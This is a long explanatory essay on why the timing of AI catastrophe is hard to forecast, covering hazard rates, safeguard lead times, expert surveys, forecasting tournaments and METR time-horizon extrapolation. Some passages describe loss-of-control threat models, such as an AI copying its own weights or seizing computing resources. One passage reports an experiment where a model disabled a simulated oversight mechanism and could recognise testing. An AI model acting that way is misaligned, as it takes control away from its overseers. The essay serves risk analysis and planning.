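# Why the timing of AI catastrophe is hard to predict, and how to plan for hazards that are hard to test

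## What does it mean to put a date on an AI catastrophe?

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. Forecasters build timelines by surveying researchers, running prediction markets and extending past trends with models. Governments, companies and charities use these timelines to judge how long they have to prepare for the dangers of advanced AI. The forecasts differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would make the best human AI researchers dispensable in 2027.

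Catastrophe here mainly means loss of control, in which AI systems come to act outside anyone's effective direction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI testing group Apollo Research, sorts such events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. The mildest are deviations that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. Deliberate misuse, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, can also be catastrophic, and most of the concepts below apply to it too.

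### Capability, possibility and event

A claim such as "catastrophe by 2030" can refer to three different dates. One is when a system with the necessary abilities first exists, most likely inside the company that developed it. Another is when a catastrophe becomes possible because such a system has, or could get, enough access to the world to cause one. The third is when a catastrophe happens, which may be years later or never. People often forecast these as one date, usually by naming a year for the capability and treating it as the year of the disaster.

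An AI catastrophe depends on more than capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for loss of control: a system must have sufficient capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them against human control, and people must deploy it where it has or can gain the opportunity to do harm. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are (such as a power grid or a financial network), which channels the AI can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. A model with access to cloud computing might create new computing resources for itself or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) elsewhere, opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

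Stix and colleagues distinguish the possibility of losing control of an AI system from the event itself. They use "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which an AI system has, or could acquire, the capabilities, resources and permissions to cause loss of control once a catalyst appears. The catalyst might be misalignment, meaning that the system tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users, or a plain malfunction. They compare the vulnerability to a powder keg and the catalyst to a spark. Capability and deployment fill the keg, while safeguards can keep it from filling or keep sparks away from it.

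The date when an AI catastrophe becomes possible and the date when one happens both depend partly on what people do in the meantime. A company can refuse to give its model a cloud account, and a regulator can keep AI out of the control rooms of power stations. Governments can slow AI development. Stix and colleagues doubt that such restraint will last, because wider permissions make a system more useful and competitors will grant them.

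The length of the gap between capability and effect is disputed. Sarma and colleagues point out that American manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, but that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap", from the AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to the time when AI does half of them, and gives it a 25% chance of being under three years and a 50% chance of being under ten. A catastrophe could still come soon after the capability, before most offices have changed much. Stix and colleagues count AI research itself as a high-stakes place to deploy AI, and that deployment happens inside the laboratory.

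### Milestones, and why medians differ

Forecasters seldom date the catastrophe. They date a milestone that they take to bring it within reach, and they have many to choose from.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest of the common labels. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and originally meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), uses the term for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

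The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Lifland and Halstead belong, has tried to replace these labels with more precise ones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that an Automated Coder exists once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In principle, this could be tested by whether the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

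Two people with different median forecasts may therefore not disagree. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045; both could be right. The gap was larger in the 2023 survey, where the median answer was 2047 for machines that beat humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues take the later milestone to require economic deployment as well as capability. But in the AI Futures Project's account of the survey, the question was when all occupations would become fully *automatable*, which is still a matter of capability, so some of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

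Even one forecaster's record can combine predictions of different events. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as a single series for AGI. But the November 2020 entry is the date by which he gave even odds that "the point of no return" would come, 2030, while the November 2023 entry is his median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs, 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people may mean when they state a timeline, from the development of a particular capability, through some impact on the physical world, to the death of every human being.

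Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and have the same data, still reach very different conclusions, so differences in definition do not explain all of the disagreement.

### Reading a timeline

Early in 2026 Kokotajlo had a distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reports that it peaked in 2028. The peak is the mode, the single most likely year. Yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. His median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth of the probability and the latest tenth, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. (Kokotajlo's own note of December 2025 gave a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. If that refers to the same curve, the interval should end somewhat before 2050.)

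The mode comes before the median because the probability curve is lopsided. Nothing can arrive earlier than today, but arrival could take decades, so the curve rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly. Ord thinks a listener who hears "four years" will understand roughly three to five, which leaves out nearly all of this information.

Mixing up the two statistics also leads to inaccurate news reports. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers had compared the most likely year in its old forecast with the output of its new model at median settings. Those figures would differ even if nobody had changed their mind. However, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030.

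It has since moved back. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development, so it is an estimate of how fast development could go rather than how fast it will go.

### Hazard rates

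Ord also divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. If the milestone has not been reached by January 2029, the first 28% is ruled out. Even with no other news, the chance for the term then starting rises from 35% to 35 out of 72, or about 49%. If the milestone is not reached in that term either, the chance for the following one becomes 13 out of 37, or about 35%.

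These are hazard rates, measured per presidential term. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Write it as *h*(*t*), and write *S*(*t*) for the probability of reaching time *t* without the event. Then

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

The chance of reaching time *t* without the event falls exponentially with the total hazard, which is the hazard rate added up from now until *t*. A steady hazard of 2% a year adds up to 0.2 over ten years. Since exp(−0.2) is about 0.82, the chance of the event within the decade is about 18%.

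The formula makes it easier to see how the chance of catastrophe depends on safeguards and on when catastrophe becomes possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe is impossible for two years and that the hazard is 5% a year after that. By year ten the hazard adds up to 0.4, which gives a 33% chance that the catastrophe has happened. Safeguards that halve the hazard lower this chance to 18%, and so does a four-year delay in when catastrophe becomes possible. By year thirty, the chance is about 50% with the safeguards and about 70% with the delay, unless people used the extra four years to reduce the hazard.

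Stix and colleagues argue, without giving numbers, that most paths through a state of vulnerability end in loss of control. If the hazard rate never drops below some fixed positive level, however small, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and *S*(*t*) goes to zero, which supports their argument. But the total can stay finite if the hazard keeps falling. A hazard that starts at 5% a year and halves every five years adds up to only 0.36 over all future time, which leaves a 70% chance that the catastrophe never happens. The argument therefore depends on whether protection can keep improving for as long as the danger lasts. This is roughly what Stix and colleagues want when they call for holding the state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension".

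Whether to believe someone's hazard rate depends on their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. Checking this requires a set of past forecasts whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting lacks such a set.

### Deadlines come before hazards

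Protection takes time to build. Its lead time runs from the decision to build it until it works, and its deadline is the last moment at which starting still gets it ready before the hazard arrives:

deadline = arrival of the hazard − lead time

If a catastrophe becomes possible in 2030 and a safeguard takes three years to build, the deadline for starting work on the safeguard is 2027, even if nothing visible happens that year.

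The deadline for starting work on a safeguard is the hazard's arrival date minus the safeguard's lead time, so it is as uncertain as the arrival date. If we assume, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the hazard arrives together with the capability, then Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve gives a safeguard with a two-year lead time a median deadline of 2028. Anyone who starts in 2028 has even odds of finishing late. For a 90% chance of being ready in time, the safeguard has to work by 2027, so its builders would have had to start in 2025, before Kokotajlo drew the curve.

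How fast a hazard approaches often depends on a doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought that a doubling time of about four months fitted the more recent models. A sixteenfold rise is four doublings, so it takes 28 months at the slower pace and 16 at the faster one. A safeguard that takes two years to prepare would be ready in time in the first case but eight months late in the second.

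Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, applies the same reasoning to takeover as a whole. He argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people can no longer significantly reduce the risk, and that this may come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rival developers are about to build their own, with no time left to persuade them of the danger. In another, the AIs are weak and narrow, but so much money depends on them that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. He allows that people may lose their influence gradually over several years, in which case the loss would have no single date.

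### Hazards that are hard to test

For many dangers, nobody needs to predict a date, because a test can show how close the danger is. Engineers can load a copy of a bridge, or of its weakest part, until it breaks, then set the weight limit well below that point. The copy fails much as the real bridge would, without endangering anyone.

Nobody can rehearse an AI takeover in this way. A full-scale rehearsal would require giving the system real access to networks, money and infrastructure, and if it succeeded, it would be the catastrophe. A smaller trial omits much of what matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that loss of control would require several abilities working together, over long periods and in the real world. Laboratory experiments have produced fragments of this, such as a model that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after being told to reach its goal "at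 all costs". The model may also recognise that it is being tested. A hazard is hard to test when nobody can produce its full form safely or faithfully, and a test that finds no problem is then only weak evidence of safety. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the available evaluations, rates the plausibility of loss of control as weak on present evidence, but attributes that rating to immature evaluation science rather than low risk.

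## How good are expert surveys and forecasting panels at dating AI progress?

Because nobody can rehearse the arrival of advanced AI, most published dates for it rest at least partly on judgement. Some researchers survey a large number of AI specialists with a single questionnaire. Others run panels, in which they question the same people repeatedly, often including both experts and superforecasters, who have strong records on short-range questions about subjects such as politics and economics. On open platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can post a forecast and revise it at any time. Since 2022, most of these forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress, though by very different amounts and not on every kind of question.

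### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known survey, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly all the questions in that round matched the earlier ones, which makes the rounds roughly comparable. However, the 2022 respondents were 738 people who had published at two large conferences, while in 2023 AI Impacts added four more venues and received 2,778 responses.

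The central question is when AI will reach "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the 2023 respondents gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that science continues undisrupted. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060. The 10% date matters more for having safeguards ready than the 50% date, which gets most of the attention, and it was only about four years away when the researchers answered.

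The 2047 date is calculated from many responses rather than given by any one respondent. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the method. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement calls. AI Impacts averages the curves and takes the year in which the average crosses 50%.

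That year can depend heavily on who answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of respondents expect the milestone between 2030 and 2040, with every year equally likely, and the other 40% are sure it will not come this century. The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2038. If about one in seven respondents moves from the first group to the second, leaving 45% in the first, the curve does not cross 50% until after 2100, more than sixty years later.

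The answers also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years by which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It gives others a set of years and asks for the probability by each. Someone with a settled view would describe the same curve either way, but respondents who are given the years tend to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framings move the dates by ten to fifteen years when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the whole shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, though it doesn't explain that shift, because both rounds used both framings. The effect suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind before they were asked.

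The gap between the 50% dates for "all tasks" (2047) and "all occupations" (2116) is stranger. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. AI Impacts put the two questions to different respondents, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers. A year earlier, the date for occupations had been 2164. The 48-year shift exaggerates how much expert opinion changed. The pooled curve takes 93 years to reach 50%, rising by an average of about half a percentage point a year, so a small change in people's probabilities moves the date by decades.

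Grace and colleagues tested the common suspicion that enthusiasts are more likely to reply to these surveys, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. A more basic weakness is that publishing good AI research does not show that someone can forecast, and most respondents have no scored record of past predictions.

Results in mathematics have since tested expert forecasts. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences, and it released the results in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one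 of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in the same month that the survey results came out, although formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

One early arrival does not refute a median forecast, because half of all events should happen before their median dates. The forecast should be judged by how much probability respondents gave to the first two years, and a median thirty years away suggests that they gave very little. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours who writes about AI timelines, gave only a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. He expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

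### Older predictions and the Metaculus date

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from 1950. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions were hard to tell apart from those of non-experts and from older predictions that had already failed. More than a third of the predictors placed human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing. Such predictions are better evidence of what feels like a comfortable distance than of when human-level AI will arrive.

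The Metaculus forecast has followed a quite different pattern. Its users forecast when the first general AI will arrive, and the site takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the median as 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. The expected wait fell from 28 years to ten in just two years.

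Without any news, the median date should move later as years pass without the event. A forecaster who expects to move the date earlier next year should move it now. So if the median moved 16 years earlier between 2021 and 2023, either the 2021 forecasters badly underrated what was coming or the 2023 forecasters overreacted to it. We can't tell which from the shift alone, and the people forecasting on an open platform also change from year to year.

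Forecasting platforms have a good general record on questions that have resolved. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Overall, events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied, although the forecasts ran systematically high or low in some highly consequential areas. AI bots are now also skilled at forecasting over these horizons. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional Metaculus forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by a margin too small to be statistically significant, whereas they had won clearly in the second quarter of 2025. These results don't show whether accuracy over months carries over to decades, and forecasters won't get feedback on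 questions about the 2040s for many years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers by having people argue. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

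By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
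| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes were far from independent. All of them depended on language models getting better, so anyone who misjudged that trend would probably have missed all four. We therefore can't simply multiply their probabilities, which would give the whole set a chance of about 2 in 1,000 on the experts' figures and about 3 in 100,000 on the superforecasters'. It is safer to count the outcomes as variations on one large surprise. They still favour the experts, who had given them about two and a half times as much probability on average.

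Across all 38 questions in the tournament, however, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but greatly overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. A general reluctance to believe in technical change therefore can't explain their errors about AI.

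Experts and superforecasters have also disagreed about how fast AI might progress. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, which suggests that some of the doubt was about whether AI would become that good at research.

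### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

When a survey draws a fresh sample each time, it is hard to tell whether the results changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to follow the same people over time. Every month it surveys experts from AI research, industry, economics and policy (339 of them at the time of its first white paper), along with superforecasters and members of the public, and collects their written reasons. The white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and half to each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible in a single pooled date. The vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were warning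 about.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when artificial general intelligence would arrive. It defined this as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

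However, those dates are conditional. The panelists first gave the probability that such a system would exist before 2100, for which the median was 80%, and then a date on the assumption that it would. On that assumption, the experts' distribution gives a 25% chance before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is nearer 2057 than 2050. This estimate is rough because it combines medians taken across different people, but the headline date of 2050 is several years too early if read as the year by which the experts give even odds.

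The question also defined AGI's arrival by opinion, asking whether more than half of the LEAP panelists would *agree* that AGI exists. Forecasters use such questions when no measurement can settle the matter. The Persuasion Tournament similarly asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists (superforecasters gave 1%, experts 9%). This makes the question answerable but changes its meaning. An early LEAP report said that experts gave a 23% probability to a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute later corrected this, after critics pointed out that the average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would *say* in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert could predict that while being certain that the scenario would not happen.

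The panel's near-term forecasts have been too low in several cases. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The leap looks smaller in light of a reader's comment on that page, which notes that the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, but not the same one, and together they had solved three. On a set that small, each extra solution adds almost seven percentage points.

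Forecasts of time horizons show a similar pattern with a better measure. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The testing organisation METR estimates it for leading models. When the spring 2026 survey opened on April 20, the longest horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR estimated a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

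The panelists have slowly raised their estimates of AI's impact. In 2025 and again in 2026, they rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. The superforecasters, who were more sceptical about AI than the experts in 2022, now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. For example, their median forecast for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, while the experts' was 2030.

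### Scoring the recent forecasts

Todd compared forecasts from several groups with actual AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the speed of progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that when company leaders promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have worked well.

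Todd's own forecasts show how large the misses could be even for someone who called himself "more bullish than most". When he joined LEAP in August 2025, he forecast the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. He expected 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had already passed his 2026 figure when 2025 ended, with a score of 40%, and by September 2026 it had scored 94%, close to what he had expected for 2030. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon. Most forecasters expected it to reach about three hours by the end of 2026, but AI passed that in the spring. Todd had predicted six hours, which looked on track in October.

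Todd attributes his errors to two causes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also been thinking about scores in percentage points instead of on a logarithmic scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects an equal step to take it from 10% to only 12% will greatly underestimate the pace of progress.

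Forecasts of little change in the wider economy held up better. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. But forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the scenario *AI 2027*, from a group whose models forecast a very early arrival, put the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion.

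An earlier survey makes the record look less one-sided. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey, open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, that asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* later scored the predictions.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
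| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media account, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right, and it was higher than the one Todd later gave for 2026. It helped that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Expecting fast progress in general did not make people more accurate. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected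 human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant.

They also underestimated one danger. OpenAI raised its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which the median respondent had given a 30% chance. Respondents had underrated the possibility that a model would qualify for the higher rating by giving enough help to people with only basic training. Many had argued that models would not invent truly novel threats, which was another way to reach that rating.

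### Is the error always towards slowness?

AI forecasts have often been too early, so we should not simply move every published date earlier. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. Many of the dates in Armstrong and Sotala's collection had also passed without human-level AI. Some recent predictions have been too early as well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that tracks famous predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed, all of them too early. These included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site picks the most publicized predictions, which tend to be the boldest.

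The recent evidence that forecasters underestimate the speed of AI progress also has selection problems. Suppose a forecaster predicted that AI would do X in 2035. If AI did X in 2025, we already know that the forecast was too late, but if AI won't do X until 2050, we can't know that the forecast was too early until 2035 has passed. So among long-range questions that have resolved early, nearly all the visible errors will be forecasts that were too late, even if the forecasters have no bias. The forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad and the Millennium Prize problems are both examples of this.

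Questions that ask for a score on a fixed date avoid this trap, because they resolve however fast AI progresses. Both groups in the Persuasion Tournament forecast too low on its three fixed-date benchmarks. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, two of them barely. A fair coin tossed five times would come up heads at least four times almost 20% of the time, so that survey alone is weak evidence of bias. Fixed-date questions also depend on which benchmarks people choose, and they tend to choose ones that AI companies are already working to beat. The questions therefore miss abilities that nobody has turned into a benchmark, perhaps because AI is bad at them.

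Even allowing for all this, I would not dismiss the pattern as an artefact. Panels with different members have made forecasts that were too low on fixed-date measures from 2022 to 2026, and also on revenue, which no benchmark designer chose.

Past errors still don't give a fixed correction to apply to today's dates, because forecasters have been updating. Moving their new dates earlier by the size of their old errors may correct for the same surprises twice. Todd thinks his forecasts improved after the end of 2025, once he had corrected his two mistakes. But the LEAP panelists had seen years of such surprises by spring 2026, and AI still made most of the progress they expected for the rest of the year within three weeks.

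Forecasters have also struggled to beat very simple rules. In the Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median beat extending the trend. Many of the questions favoured these rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. For AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong, and extending the trend requires choosing which trend to extend, a choice Todd got wrong in early 2025.

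## How do models turn trends into a date, and why do the dates move?

Many published AI timelines start by extending a trend, as the simple rule in the Persuasion Tournament does. The simplest models extend one measured quantity until it reaches a level that seems to matter. More elaborate ones add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. All of them need at least one input that nobody has measured, and the date can depend heavily on it.

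### From a set of tasks to a date

Forecasters have relied most on METR's time horizon. METR asks people with the relevant skills to do a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering and machine learning, and times them. The time a task takes a person serves as the measure of its difficulty. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

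$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^k}$$

Here *P*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half, so *H* is the 50% time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person five hours, though it may need only minutes for each.

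METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. The estimate depends on which years are included. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

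To get a date, a forecaster also has to choose the horizon at which the milestone arrives. If the horizon now is *H*<sub>now</sub>, the target is *H*<sub>target</sub> and the doubling time is *d* months, then the wait in months is

$$t = d \log_2\left(\frac{H_{\text{target}}}{H_{\text{now}}}\right)$$

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come.

METR updated its estimates on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If we treat the week as a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and assume that AI can automate coding once its horizon reaches a working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon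 must grow 50-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about 20 months from November 2026, or July 2028.

Other targets, or the seven-month doubling time of the longer record, give very different dates:

| Target horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year | July 2028 | March 2030 |
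| Three working years | January 2029 | February 2031 |
| 125 working years | September 2030 | March 2034 |

People have seriously proposed every target in this table. Kokotajlo's requirement for the Automated Coder was three years until spring 2026, when he cut it to one. Lifland's was about 125 years in December 2025. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, commenting on the model that used these figures, suggested that a month might be enough. No Automated Coder exists yet, so nobody can check which figure is right.

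The date also depends on the success rate required. The AI Futures Project sets its target for the 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is a fifth as long, reaching the same target takes another 2.3 doublings, which adds eight months at the faster pace and 16 at the slower.

Extrapolation can also go wrong over a few months, even with no target to guess. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. Because growth might have sped up, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts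 for software engineering much too conservative. The horizon of a working week reported in November is around the top of her range, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

### Where the tests run out

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, but Opus 4.6 completed nearly all the tasks in its test set. Cotra, who now works at METR, says the set also had few very long tasks, and that METR had more often guessed how long those take humans instead of measuring it.

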